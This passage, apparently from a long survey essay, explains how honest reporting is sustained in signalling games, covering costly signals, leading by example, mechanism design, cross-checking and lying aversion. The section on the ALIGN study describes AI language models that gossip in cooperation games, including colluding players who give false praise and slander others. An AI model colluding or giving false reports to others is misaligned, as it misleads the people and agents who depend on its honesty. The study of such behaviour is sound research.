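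Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that honest signallers need not give up anything, even when interests conflict. They constructed equilibria with free honest signals for Grafen's game and another standard signalling game, and advised biologists to measure what an animal would lose by deviating from the equilibrium instead of what it gives up there. The skipper example shows why. In each row below, trust is worth 10 and the crews ask for the fewest days that keep unreliable skippers away.

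| Cost of a day to a reliable skipper | Cost of a day to an unreliable skipper | Days required | What a reliable skipper pays | What an unreliable skipper would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The last column never changes, because lying must cost at least as much as being trusted is worth. The cost to honest skippers can be anything from 0 to 10. If they enjoy the course, the signal costs them nothing and the crews can still rely on it.

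Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) restate the correction in the title of their paper, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. An experiment with human participants, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested whether it is enough for high-quality senders to bear a cost, or whether the trade-off a sender faces must depend on her quality. The results supported the need for a trade-off that depends on quality.

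A liar can also be penalised after sending the signal. *How online misinformation works* (2025), a paper that applies signalling theory to false news, gives the example of status badges, markings by which animals advertise that they win fights. Weak animals are deterred from bluffing because others punish bluffers. Among people, a liar may lose partners and influence. These penalties have the advantage of sparing honest speakers, but somebody has to discover the lie first.

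### Leading by example

A contribution can be a costly signal. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asked how a leader can get rational people to follow her voluntarily when she has reason to mislead them. In his model, a team leader knows how much the team's work will return and always wants the others to work harder. Telling them the return is high would be cheap talk, so she works hard herself where they can see it.

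Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested the idea in a two-player game. Each player either keeps 40 pence or contributes it. A contribution pays each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and only one player, the leader, knows which.

| What a contribution returns to each player | What contributing costs the leader, net of her own return | What the follower's contribution is worth to her |
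| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | −20 (a gain) | 60 |

A follower who can't see what the leader did expects a return of 30 pence, less than the 40 he would give up by contributing, so a selfish follower keeps his money. If he sees her contribute, he can rule out a return of 0, because she would have lost 40 pence and gained nothing from his joining in. The return must then be 30 or 60, which averages 45, so he does better to contribute. A leader who knows that the return is 30 can foresee this, and she contributes too because she loses 10 pence on her own contribution but gains 30 from his. In the only equilibrium, both contribute exactly when that is best for the pair.

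It helps that the signal is imprecise. If the follower knew that the return was 30, the players would be in a prisoner's dilemma and, if selfish, would both keep their money and end with 40 pence instead of 60. The follower contributes because he can't tell whether the return is 30 or 60. Unlike the course ashore, the signal also isn't wasted, since the leader's contribution produces part of what the pair wants.

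Potters and colleagues had 192 students in Nottingham play 18 rounds with changing partners. In some sessions followers saw the leader's choice before making their own, and in others they did not. To separate information from reciprocity, the experimenters also ran both versions with followers who knew the return. The interesting case is a return of 30:

| Contribution rates at a return of 30 pence | Leader's choice hidden | Leader's choice visible |
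| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders, when only they know the return | 15% | 75% |
| Followers, when only leaders know the return | 29% | 64% |
| Leaders, when both know the return | 16% | 27% |
| Followers, when both know the return | 27% | 9% |

When only leaders knew the return, making their choices visible raised total contributions by about 50 per cent, and earnings rose from 78 to 91 per cent of the maximum. Followers copied 81 per cent of contributions and 92 per cent of refusals. Leaders seem to have expected to be copied from the start, since 75 per cent of those with a return of 30 contributed in the first round.

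Reciprocity had a much smaller effect. When both players knew that the return was 30, followers matched a leader's contribution a third of the time and never contributed if she had not. At that rate a leader exactly breaks even, since she pays 10 pence for a one-in-three chance of 30. Most leaders kept their money, as did their followers, and letting followers see the leader's choice did not raise total contributions.

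The game was favourable to signalling. Potters and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium predicted behaviour well because it was the only one, was efficient and paid both players equally. They note that the equilibrium predicted behaviour less well in an experiment by Meidinger and Villeval, which used a more complicated game without these features. They also point out that Hermalin's model leaves out cases in which one person's giving makes another's less necessary. In those cases, a visible first contribution often reduces the total.

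### What happens when the leader can also talk

A follower can infer from a leader's contribution only that the return isn't zero. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (working paper 2010, journal article 2011), Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters asked what happens if the leader can also report the return. They used almost the same game, with visible contributions and payoffs in points instead of pence, but made each contribution worth twice as much to the other player as to the contributor. At the intermediate return, each player gets 90 points if both contribute and 40 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 30 and the other player gets 100.

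Contributions alone should again produce the efficient outcome, but letting the leader also report the return can prevent it. Suppose the return is intermediate and the leader says so. If she contributed, a selfish follower would keep his points and end with 100, so a leader who expects that keeps hers too, and each ends with 40. If she instead contributes and says that the return is high, he contributes and both get 90. She should therefore lie unless she would give up more than 50 points to avoid lying, in which case both lose 50 points.

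Before anyone knows the return, the follower is better off with a leader who would lie. But if the return turns out to be intermediate, the follower would have done even better by knowing the truth and free-riding.

Messages could in theory also lead to worse equilibria, including one in which the leader never contributes and the follower contributes on her word. Serra-Garcia and colleagues reject this equilibrium by considering what the follower should conclude if the leader did contribute. Only a leader with a high return could gain by contributing, so the follower should contribute too, and a high-return leader would then prefer to contribute. With a stricter test of the same kind, they rule out every equilibrium with inefficient contributions, as long as messages are free.

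If the leader can be vague, she can avoid both lying and telling the damaging truth. She can say the return is "intermediate or high", which is true in both cases. This gives the follower enough reason to contribute, but only if leaders with a high return say it too. If they say "high" instead, a follower who thinks it through will take "intermediate or high" to mean "intermediate".

The experiment had 96 participants in Tilburg, who played 21 rounds with changing partners and roles. Some leaders could send no message. Others had to name one of the three returns, and others again could name any combination of returns or leave the message blank. When the return was intermediate, leaders sent these messages:

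| Message at an intermediate return | Leaders who had to be precise | Leaders who could be vague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "High" | 63% | 28% |
| "Intermediate" | 28% | 28% |
| "Low" | 8% | 4% |
| Several returns, or blank | – | 40% |

Leaders who had to state the return precisely mostly lied. When a leader contributed and said "high", 84 per cent of followers contributed too. The share was 33 per cent when she contributed but admitted that the return was intermediate, about the same as in the earlier experiment when followers knew they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

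Leaders replaced many of their lies with vague messages, but did not use them as the theory requires. When the return was high, 78 per cent of those who could be vague just said "high", so vague messages tended to come from leaders who were hiding bad news. Followers hardly reacted to the vagueness. They contributed in 87 per cent of cases after a leader had contributed and said "high", 74 per cent after "intermediate", 71 per cent after "intermediate or high" and 79 per cent after a blank message, and these differences were not statistically significant. Serra-Garcia and colleagues think followers failed to see that vagueness hid bad news. By the researchers' own calculation, though, contributing after a blank message was still just worthwhile, so followers made little or no mistake in that case.

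Some of the drop in lying may have been due to a smaller gain from lying rather than to scruples. A leader with an intermediate return who contributed got 30 points, plus another 60 if the follower also contributed. Given followers' average response rates, when messages had to be precise she could expect about 80 points from saying "high" and about 50 from telling the truth. When messages could be vague, she could expect about 82 from saying "high" and about 75 from telling the truth. The gain from lying fell from about 31 points to about 8, and leaders had many rounds in which to notice this.

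Neither kind of message changed overall earnings much. Pairs earned 87 per cent of the maximum without messages, 86 per cent with precise ones and 87 per cent when vagueness was possible. At the intermediate return, earnings were lowest with precise messages, at 76 per cent compared with 80 per cent without messages, as one would expect if some leaders' honesty reduced their pair's earnings. But each version had only four independent groups of players, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

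### Free messages and nearly free ones

Serra-Garcia and colleagues note that a dislike of lying turns free messages into costly signals, and the fourth view builds on this idea. It raises the question of how much more a report must cost a liar than an honest sender for the receiver to believe it.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, study this idea in a model of two groups whose members meet and choose between peace and conflict. A normal player gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual conflict, and *g*, between 0 and 1, from attacking a peaceful opponent. She loses *ℓ* if she keeps the peace and is attacked. Normal players prefer peace if they are confident enough that their opponent will choose it too, but bad players always fight. One player can send a message before both act.

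If messages are free, they carry no information. Let *q* be the probability that a normal receiver keeps the peace after a given message. Against such a receiver, a normal sender expects *q*(1 + *ℓ*) − *ℓ* from peace and *qg* from attacking, and chooses whichever is larger. A bad sender expects *qg*. All of these payoffs grow with *q*, so every sender wants to send whichever message makes peace most likely, and talk fails as it did between Sally and Rayco.

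The proof depends on every type of sender wanting the receiver to cooperate, and cheap talk can have more effect in other models of conflict. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite work by Baliga and Sjöström on arms races, in which cheap talk can make a race very unlikely if few players are determined to arm.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then attach a tiny cost to the peaceful message. The cost is lowest for normal senders whose last encounter looked peaceful, higher for normal senders whose last encounter looked hostile, and at least as high for bad senders as for that second group. They claim that only the first group now sends the message and that the receiver sometimes responds with peace. The probability of peace has to be small, in proportion to the cost, or the others would send the message too. But their proof seems to have a gap. When a peaceful response is this unlikely, the sender still does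 best to attack after sending the message, and by the paper's earlier result, a receiver who knows this should not respond with peace.

The basic idea does work for the skippers. Suppose a quarter of them are reliable and the crews again trust anyone whose chance of being reliable is at least one half. Trust is worth 10, and a short pledge costs a reliable skipper 0.05 and an unreliable one 0.1. In one equilibrium, every reliable skipper and a third of the unreliable ones make the pledge, and the crews trust one pledge in a hundred. An unreliable skipper who pledges gives up 0.1 for a one-in-a-hundred chance of 10, so he is indifferent between pledging and not pledging, while a reliable one gains 0.05 on average. Half of those who pledge are reliable, so the crews are also indifferent between trusting a pledge and not trusting it.

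The pledge has thus raised the probability that its maker is reliable from a quarter to a half, whereas a free one would have given the crews no information. But it rarely leads to cooperation. In general, the chance of winning trust multiplied by the value of that trust can't exceed what the message costs a liar, or every liar would send it. A message can carry some information even if it costs liars only slightly more than honest senders, but it can't win much trust unless the cost of lying is substantial.

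### When nobody can see the contribution

Leading by example works because the follower sees what the leader does. When Potters and colleagues hid the leader's choice, leaders with a return of 30 pence contributed 15 per cent of the time instead of 75. In the linear public goods game with hidden contributions, a player who gives 20 points earns less but sends no signal. The same is true of a skipper who stays out of the nursery grounds when nobody is watching. He could volunteer for a camera, which would be easier for him than for a skipper with something to hide, but the others would then be relying on the footage rather than his word.

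A player could instead show that she means to contribute by visibly giving something up, for instance by destroying some of her points in front of the group. Suppose the other three players will give everything if they trust her and nothing if they don't. Their trust raises her payoff from 20 to 32 if she then gives her own 20 points, a gain of 12, and from 20 to 44 if she keeps them, a gain of 24. Destroying a point lowers her payoff by the same amount in either case. To deter a free-rider, the group would have to demand that she destroy at least 24 points, which is twice what a contributor stands to gain and more than either has to begin with. A free-rider will therefore always be willing to destroy more points than a contributor to look trustworthy, unless contributors value cooperation for something besides the points.

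## Third view: rules and repeated play can make honest reporting pay

If a group can't tell free-riders from contributors by what they give up, it can try to change the consequences of a report. It might attach payments to what members say, or let today's reports affect how members treat one another later. Either way, the aim is to make telling the truth the best choice even for a selfish member.

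### Payments for the truth

Rules for collecting reports could take countless forms, such as votes, auctions and rounds of haggling. The revelation principle, which economists worked out in the 1970s, makes the search for good rules manageable. In an equilibrium under any such rules, each agent acts on her private information. The agents could instead report this information to an administrator, who would act for each of them as someone with the reported information would have acted in that equilibrium. If an agent could gain by misreporting, she could also have gained under the original rules by acting as someone with different information would. No agent can gain that way in equilibrium, so each does at least as well by telling the truth.

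Incentive-compatible rules can therefore achieve any result that other rules achieve in equilibrium. Rules are incentive compatible when no agent gains by misreporting, given that the others report truthfully. The principle assumes that the administrator sticks to the rules after hearing the reports. Rayco had made no such commitment, and chose the job that suited it best after hearing Sally's report. The principle also does not rule out the agents settling on a different equilibrium in which they lie.

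To see what payments can do, suppose two neighbours can drain a shared field at a total cost of 4. Each is equally likely to value the project at 3.5 ("keen") or 1 ("lukewarm"), and only that neighbour knows which. The project is worth doing unless both are lukewarm.

Suppose each neighbour's payment depends on what both of them report. If both claim to be keen, each pays 2. If only one does, she pays 3 and the other pays 1. A keen neighbour who tells the truth gains 1.5 if the other is also keen and 0.5 if he isn't, or 1 on average. If she claims to be lukewarm, the project goes ahead only when the other is keen, but she then pays only 1 and gains 2.5, or 1.25 on average, so she does better by lying. When two keen neighbours both lie, the project doesn't go ahead, even though it is worth 7 to them together.

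D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, showed how to remove the temptation. With equal shares of 2, a keen neighbour gains 1.5 from the project and a lukewarm one loses 1. Each neighbour also receives a payment from the other, equal to the other's expected gain from the project given her report. If she says she is keen, the project is certain to go ahead, and his expected gain is ½ × 1.5 − ½ × 1 = 0.25. If she says she is lukewarm, it goes ahead only when he is keen, and his expected gain is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. The keen neighbour therefore pays the lukewarm one a net 0.5 when their reports differ, and the payments cancel when they agree. Economists call these expected-externality payments.

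| Average gain | Keen, tells the truth | Keen, claims to be lukewarm | Lukewarm, tells the truth | Lukewarm, claims to be keen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charges by report | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Equal shares plus expected-externality payments | 1.25 | 1 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Both types now do better by reporting honestly, and the neighbours need no outside money. This works because each neighbour's payoff includes the other's average gain, so she wants the decision that is best for the two of them together, and an honest report leads to it.

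But a lukewarm neighbour expects to lose 0.25, and he would rather stay out. No other payments would fix this. Let a lone lukewarm neighbour pay *p*, so that the keen one pays 4 − *p*. A keen neighbour gets 0.5 + *p*/2 on average from telling the truth and 1.75 − *p*/2 from lying, so *p* must be at least 1.25 to keep her honest. A lukewarm neighbour will join only if *p* is at most 1. (Treating the two neighbours differently doesn't help. If lopsided rules worked, so would the same rules with the roles drawn by lot, which treat both alike.)

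Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good. They proved that when it is uncertain which of them values the good more, no rules can simultaneously give both sides a reason to report their values honestly, ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the good more, require no outside money, and leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part.

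The neighbours have to give up one of these things. An outsider could add 0.5 whenever only one of them is keen. Or they could charge by report but drain the field only three times in four when the reports differ, which is just enough to stop a keen neighbour from lying. They could also sign up before either knows her own value. Each then expects to gain 0.5, so both are willing to join, but somebody has to enforce the agreement later.

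Repeated dealings can keep people in the arrangement. Suppose the neighbours face a series of such projects, with fresh values each time, and anyone who stays out once loses the arrangement for good. A lukewarm neighbour saves 0.25 by staying out today but gives up an average of 0.5 on every later project. He does better to stay in if each project counts at least a third as much to him as the one before.

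Future favours can also replace money as a reward for honest reporting. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) analyses firms that fix prices together while each privately knows its current costs. The cartel earns the most when firms with high costs give up sales to firms with low costs, but a firm has no reason to admit to high costs if it only loses business by doing so. In the most profitable schemes, firms that give up sales can expect a larger share of the market later.

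### Reporting on what others did

These payments deal with hidden types. When the problem is a hidden action, the group needs evidence of what each member did, and that evidence is often spread among the members. In repeated play with private monitoring, each agent sees only her own imperfect evidence of what the others did. In the standard example, a firm can't see whether its rivals are giving secret discounts, but a fall in its own sales suggests they might be.

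Punishment based on private evidence is hard to coordinate, because a firm that cuts its prices when it suspects a rival looks to everyone else like a firm that is cheating. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) and *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) showed that players can solve this problem by telling each other what they have seen. After the players have acted and gathered their evidence, they all report it publicly, so everyone has the same record to act on. A player has nothing to gain by lying, because the others treat him according to their reports about him, and his own report doesn't affect that treatment.

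Suppose some skippers agree to stay out of the nursery grounds. Poaching there is worth 1 a month to a skipper. Each month, a neighbour sees suspicious signs with probability 0.1 if the skipper stayed out and 0.3 if he poached. Since poaching raises the risk of a bad report by 0.2, the report must reduce the value of his future catch by at least 5 to deter him. A skipper who never poaches then loses at least 0.5 a month on average to false alarms.

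With three skippers, this loss need not be wasteful, because the group can give the forgone catch to the third skipper, who made no report. With two, the catch could go only to the skipper who made the report, and he would then report suspicious signs every month. To keep the reports honest, the pair has to let the catch go to waste.

Compte found that players can reduce this loss by delaying their reports. The skippers might report only every few months, and punish only when every one of those months looked suspicious.

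| Months between reports | Chance of punishment if honest | Added chance from poaching in one month | Loss needed to deter it | Honest skipper's average loss per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 500 | 0.17 |

Honest skippers lose less because long runs of bad luck are rare. But the skippers must keep their observations to themselves until the next report. If one learnt after the first month that his neighbour had seen nothing suspicious, he could poach freely for the rest of the period. The threatened loss also grows tenfold with each extra month, but it cannot exceed what a skipper's future on the grounds is worth to him. The method therefore works only with patient players, who give the future nearly as much weight as the present.

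Both papers prove folk theorems for such players, which state that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for all of them than some punishment outcome. Compte's version requires at least three players, though he finds that two can almost always get close to an efficient outcome. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, extends Compte's technique to correlated evidence. Correlation makes delayed reports less effective because a skipper can use what he saw to guess what his neighbour saw, and so guess when it is safe to cheat.

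Who can observe whom also matters. In *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Laclau (2012) considers players on a network whose payoffs depend only on their own and their neighbours' actions. Her folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same set of neighbours. If two do, the others may be able to tell that one of them cheated but not which.

Cooperation doesn't always require communication. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves a folk theorem for two patient players in a prisoner's dilemma who cannot communicate. The result holds however inaccurate their evidence is, provided that the errors in one player's evidence are independent of those in the other's.

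### Checking one report against another

A player whose report has no effect on his own treatment is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. He has a reason to be honest if his evidence resembles another player's and he does better when their reports agree.

In *On Communication and Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2016) showed how a cartel can use this. Its members tell each other their unaudited sales figures. The argument depends on the firms' sales being closely correlated when they charge similar prices, and much less correlated when one secretly undercuts the other. Suppose two firms are each equally likely to have high or low sales, and their sales match 90 per cent of the time as long as both keep to the agreed price. If their reports differ, they start a price war. A firm with high sales thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its rival will also report high sales, so it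 reports the truth to make a price war less likely.

A firm that secretly cuts its price can no longer tell how its rival is doing. If the rival's sales are now low 60 per cent of the time, the price-cutter's best lie is always to report low sales. The two firms' reports still differ 40 per cent of the time, which raises the risk of a price war from 10 to 40 per cent. If the rival had only its own sales to go by, it would see low sales 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, which is much weaker evidence of a price cut. Unverifiable reports therefore help the cartel keep prices high at its customers' expense.

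Cross-checking can deter lying even if the speakers never meet again. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies two experts with the same interests who advise a decision-maker. If both have seen the same evidence and their reports conflict, she knows that one of them has lied, though not which. She can deter lying by responding to conflicting reports with an action that is bad for both experts whatever the truth is, if there is one. The paper proves that such an action exists when the experts choose the evidence that suits them best.

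On his own, the skipper who wants a quota 0.25 above the true abundance *t* can tell the regulator nothing. Suppose instead that two such skippers know *t* and report it separately, and that the regulator sets a quota of zero if they disagree. This is reasonable if she takes disagreement as a sign that the ground is empty. If both tell the truth, each loses 0.25², or 0.0625. If one lies, each loses (*t* + 0.25)², which is at least as much, and is 0.5625 when *t* is 0.5. An honest report is then best for each, and the regulator learns *t* exactly. The result is fragile, because skippers with even slightly different evidence would often disagree honestly, and skippers who talked beforehand could both report *t* + 0.25.

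A single speaker's reports can also serve as a check on one another. Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games*, consider households with solar panels that report how much electricity they use. The meter records only consumption minus production, so a household can understate its use. They propose charging each household for what it reports, plus a penalty of *r* times any change from its previous report. In the simplest version, true use is constant and the meter reveals it with probability *p* in each of *T* rounds. A household that has understated its use then has to correct its report and pay the penalty. Honesty is best from the start if

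*r* ≥ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ] / [*p* − *p*(1 − *p*)ᵀ⁻¹].

With *p* = 0.5, the penalty rate has to be 3 for two rounds, 2.33 for three and just over 2 for ten. A lie is more likely to be discovered in a longer game, so a lower penalty rate is enough.

### Paying for reports that match

Websites that collect reviews face a similar problem, since they rarely know how good a product is. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) examines payments that depend on what another reviewer says. In its example, Alice has hired a plumber who is probably good. If he does good work for her, she thinks his next client is 87 per cent likely to be satisfied, compared with 39 per cent if he does bad work. The website pays her $1.54 for a positive review or $2.62 for a negative one, but only if her review matches another client's.

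| Alice's experience | Expected payment for a positive review | Expected payment for a negative review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

If the other client is honest, Alice earns a dollar more by being honest too. The website has to pay more for a negative review because satisfied clients are more common, and Alice would otherwise tend to call even bad work good. If a rival plumber offered her $5 for a bad review, the website would have to raise its payments until honesty earned her over $5 more than lying.

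Clients can match each other's reviews without being honest. Each earns $1.54 if all of them always write positive reviews and $2.62 if all always write negative ones, but only about $1.41 on average if all are honest. Both ways of lying are equilibria because no client gains by being the only one to disagree. Jurca and Faltings report that with two possible reviews and one other client for comparison, every incentive-compatible scheme has a lying equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Comparing each review with several others doesn't help by itself, because the cheapest incentive-compatible scheme pays only for unanimous agreement.

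Their remedy is to pay a client most when all but one of the other reviews agree with the client's, and to give a small reward for contradicting a unanimous group. Even a good plumber sometimes does bad work, so a perfect record is suspicious. With at least four reviewers, they can always find payments for which honesty is the only equilibrium where everyone follows the same simple strategy. This deters clients who might coordinate on a lie after reading the same blog post. It can't deter one person posing as all the reviewers, or a group whose members all collude and can pay each other, because they will submit the reviews that earn the most in total, whatever the plumber did.

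### Why gossip needs its own incentive

In large groups, people often deal with strangers and rely on gossip to learn how those strangers have treated others. Cooperation can then rest on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Odouard and Price (2022), in *Tit for Tattling*, point out that most models of indirect reciprocity assume that gossip is honest. Someone who passes on a stranger's reputation usually gains nothing from getting it right. The listener also cannot easily return the honesty, because reputations matter most when speaker and listener are unlikely to meet again.

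To study what the gossip should contain, Odouard and Price compare three norms for judging someone who has just helped or refused a partner.

| Partner's reputation | What the person did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Refused | Bad | Good | Good |
| Bad | Helped | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Refused | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Good | Helped | Good | Good | Good |

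Image scoring gives a bad reputation to people who refuse to help defectors, even though the norm depends on those refusals. Stern judging gives them a good reputation instead. For gossip to be honest, Odouard and Price add, third parties must be able to observe an exchange and report whether the gossip about it was true, so that liars also lose their good reputation. People who keep quiet should fare no better than liars. They also find that occasional mistakes help by revealing people who would never report a defector. When everybody cooperates, these people look like everyone else and can spread until the group can no longer defend itself.

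*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ALIGN, a system in which AI language models play cooperation games and gossip publicly about each other. It also analyses the underlying game for selfish players. Players pair up in every round, and no two players meet more than once. One player in each pair, the donor, can give up an amount *c* to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. The recipient then posts a public message about what the donor did, and both players switch roles in the next round.

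If the game has a known last round, nobody gives in that round, so nobody has a reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. If it goes on for ever but nobody gossips, giving can't affect how future partners behave, and again nobody gives. With gossip, players might help only those whom nobody has ever reported for refusing. Let *γ*, the discount factor, be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. Someone who always gives pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* again in the one after, and so on, for a total of

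−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + … = (*γb* − *c*) / (1 − *γ*²).

Someone who refuses to give gets nothing from then on, so giving is worthwhile if *γ* is at least *c*/*b*. For example, if the benefit is five times the cost, the next round needs to count only a fifth as much as this one.

Gossip is honest in this equilibrium because a recipient's message affects the donor's future but not the recipient's own, which leaves her indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A small bribe, a grudge or some effort in writing the message would be enough to change that. Zhu and colleagues note there is still an equilibrium in which everyone always refuses.

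The proof omits the case of a donor whose partner has a bad reputation. The strategy tells her to refuse him, but he would report the refusal truthfully, and she would get a bad reputation herself. If *γ* is above *c*/*b*, she does better by helping him, so a player who refuses to give loses little. Image scoring has the same weakness. A norm such as standing, under which people can refuse a partner with a bad reputation without damaging their own, would probably repair most of the argument.

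The models donated 0 to 36 per cent of the time without gossip and 60 to 100 per cent of the time with it. When Zhu and colleagues added two players who never gave, praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models still earned more than the colluders. These models compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping players who had refused them. But the test included only two colluders, so the result may not extend to a group in which most gossip is false.

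### Punishment and talk when nobody knows who should give what

Robbett (2016), in *Sustaining cooperation in heterogeneous groups*, tested several of these remedies on people who each knew only their own stake in a public good. Groups of three stayed together for ten rounds, and each player could contribute up to four tokens per round. The two "high" players in a group did best for themselves by giving 2 tokens and best for the group by giving 4. The "low" player did best for themselves by giving 0 and best for the group by giving 2. Players could see what the others gave but not which type they were, so a player who gave 2 might be a generous low type or a selfish high one.

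In some groups, players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In others, they could chat before each round, either freely or without mentioning their types. In another version, the computer taxed players who gave less than the average of the other two and passed the money to those who gave more. Robbett then repeated most of these versions with the types public.

| Average tokens given per group and round | Types private | Types public |
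| --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Punishment | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Chat, but not about types | 6.5 | – |
| Free chat | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Tax and bonus | 9.1 | 9.4 |

(Selfish players would give 4 tokens between them, and 10 would be best for the group.)

Punishment had no significant effect on total contributions. When types were private, players who gave nothing were punished more than half the time, but those who gave 2 were punished only 9 per cent of the time. High types could pass as low types, and the high types who gave 2 earned more than those who gave more. Low types made up a third of each group but received about 70 per cent of the punishment. Making types public helped some groups a lot, and four of the 11 kept contributions close to the best level. In the others, many high types still wouldn't give more than 2.

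A high player who posed as a low one could give 2 tokens instead of 4 and earn 90 points a round instead of 80, as long as the others kept giving. Yet 70 per cent of players in the free-chat groups announced their type in the first round, and only two of them lied. Both were high players who then gave what a cooperative low player would, and their groups contributed only about half as much as the other groups.

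The rules probably don't explain this honesty, since nothing in the game penalised a false announcement. Robbett suggests that players may not have noticed the advantage of lying until they had already told the truth, or that they may dislike lying. She also cites experiments in which people often misreported their values even though the rules made honesty their best choice. Rules that make honesty the best choice in theory therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for honest reporting in the laboratory.

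The tax worked about as well as free chat, but it required contributions to be visible. When everyone gave the ideal amount, it also moved 12 points a round from the low player to the high ones, leaving the low player with 68 points and the others with 86. Low players strongly disagreed that this was fair. They still earned more than the 50 points they would have earned from selfish play, so they had less reason to stay out than the lukewarm neighbour.

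### What honest reporting depends on

Rewarding honest reports with payments requires someone who can collect the money, including from people who would rather not take part. If nobody can, future favours may work instead, but only among patient people who expect to keep dealing with each other. Cross-checking also requires that someone else has evidence related to the report. This is plausible for reports about fish stocks or plumbers, but less so for how burdensome a colleague finds her share of the work. The people whose reports serve as checks must also not agree on a story beforehand, which may be hard to prevent because people with evidence about the same thing are often acquainted.

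Rules and repeated play can do little to encourage honest reports in the public goods game with hidden contributions. If players learn the total after each round and expect to play indefinitely, they can threaten to stop giving whenever the total falls below 80, and they don't need announcements to do so. If they learn nothing until the end, they have no evidence to check a player's claim that he gave 20 points. A longer game or larger payments for matching reports wouldn't make that claim more credible.

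## Fourth view: agents who dislike lying can trust one another's reports

Even when nobody sees contributions or pays for honest reports, a player's claim to have given 20 points can be informative if some of those who gave nothing would rather not lie. Suppose that half of a large group gave 20 points and half gave nothing. A third of those who gave nothing admit it because they dislike lying, and everyone else claims to have given 20. Hearing a player make that claim then raises the probability that it is true from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3), or 0.6.

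### Lying costs and guilt

The simplest way to model a dislike of lying is as a lying cost. If a speaker's material payoff is *π*, her utility is

*π* − *k* if she says something she believes to be false, and *π* if she doesn't.

Here *k* measures how much she dislikes lying. In other versions, the cost grows with the size of the lie.

Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg set out the usual formula in 2007 in *Guilt in Games*. In simplified form, the speaker's utility is

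*π* − *g* × (the amount by which her actions leave others with less than she thinks they expected).

In the linear public goods game, each point a player gives costs her 0.6 points and brings the other three 1.2 points in total. If a guilt-averse player gives less than she thinks the others expect, each missing point saves her 0.6 and adds 1.2 × *g* to her guilt, so she gives exactly what she thinks they expect if *g* is above 0.5. A player with a lying cost of *k* ignores the others' expectations and gives nothing unless she has promised to. She keeps a promise to give all 20 points if *k* is above 12, because giving them costs her 12 points.

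| Situation | Player with a lying cost (*k* above 12) | Guilt-averse player (*g* above 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She has promised nothing but thinks the others expect 20 points | Gives nothing | Gives 20 |
| She has promised 20 points but thinks nobody believed her | Gives 20 | Gives nothing |
| She gave nothing, and her report can no longer affect anyone's payoff | Tells the truth | Has no reason to tell the truth |

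Guilt aversion can thus give someone a reason to contribute, while an aversion to lying only gives her a reason to make her words match her deeds. A guilt-averse player can also avoid guilt by warning the others not to expect much. A player who dislikes lying can avoid it by staying silent or saying something vague but true, as many leaders did in the experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters.

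### Why reports can be inflated and still informative

A dislike of lying changes what the biased skipper can tell the regulator. He still knows the abundance *t* and wants a quota of *t* + *b*, while she wants *t*. Suppose he also loses *k*(*m* − *t*)² if he reports an abundance of *m*, so that bigger lies hurt him more.

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study this situation when abundance has no upper limit. They find an equilibrium in which every skipper exaggerates, but the regulator knows by how much and so learns the truth exactly, however small *k* is.

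To see why, suppose that all skippers exaggerate by *v* and that the regulator subtracts *v* from every report. If one of them raises his report by a tiny amount *ε*, she raises his quota by *ε*. His loss from a quota that is too small falls by about 2*bε*, while his lying cost rises by about 2*kvε*. He has no reason to change his report if these are equal, which happens when

*v* = *b*/*k*.

With *b* = 0.25 and *k* = 1, skippers add 0.25 and the regulator takes it off again. (Those with the poorest grounds exaggerate less, since they have hardly anyone below them to distinguish themselves from.)

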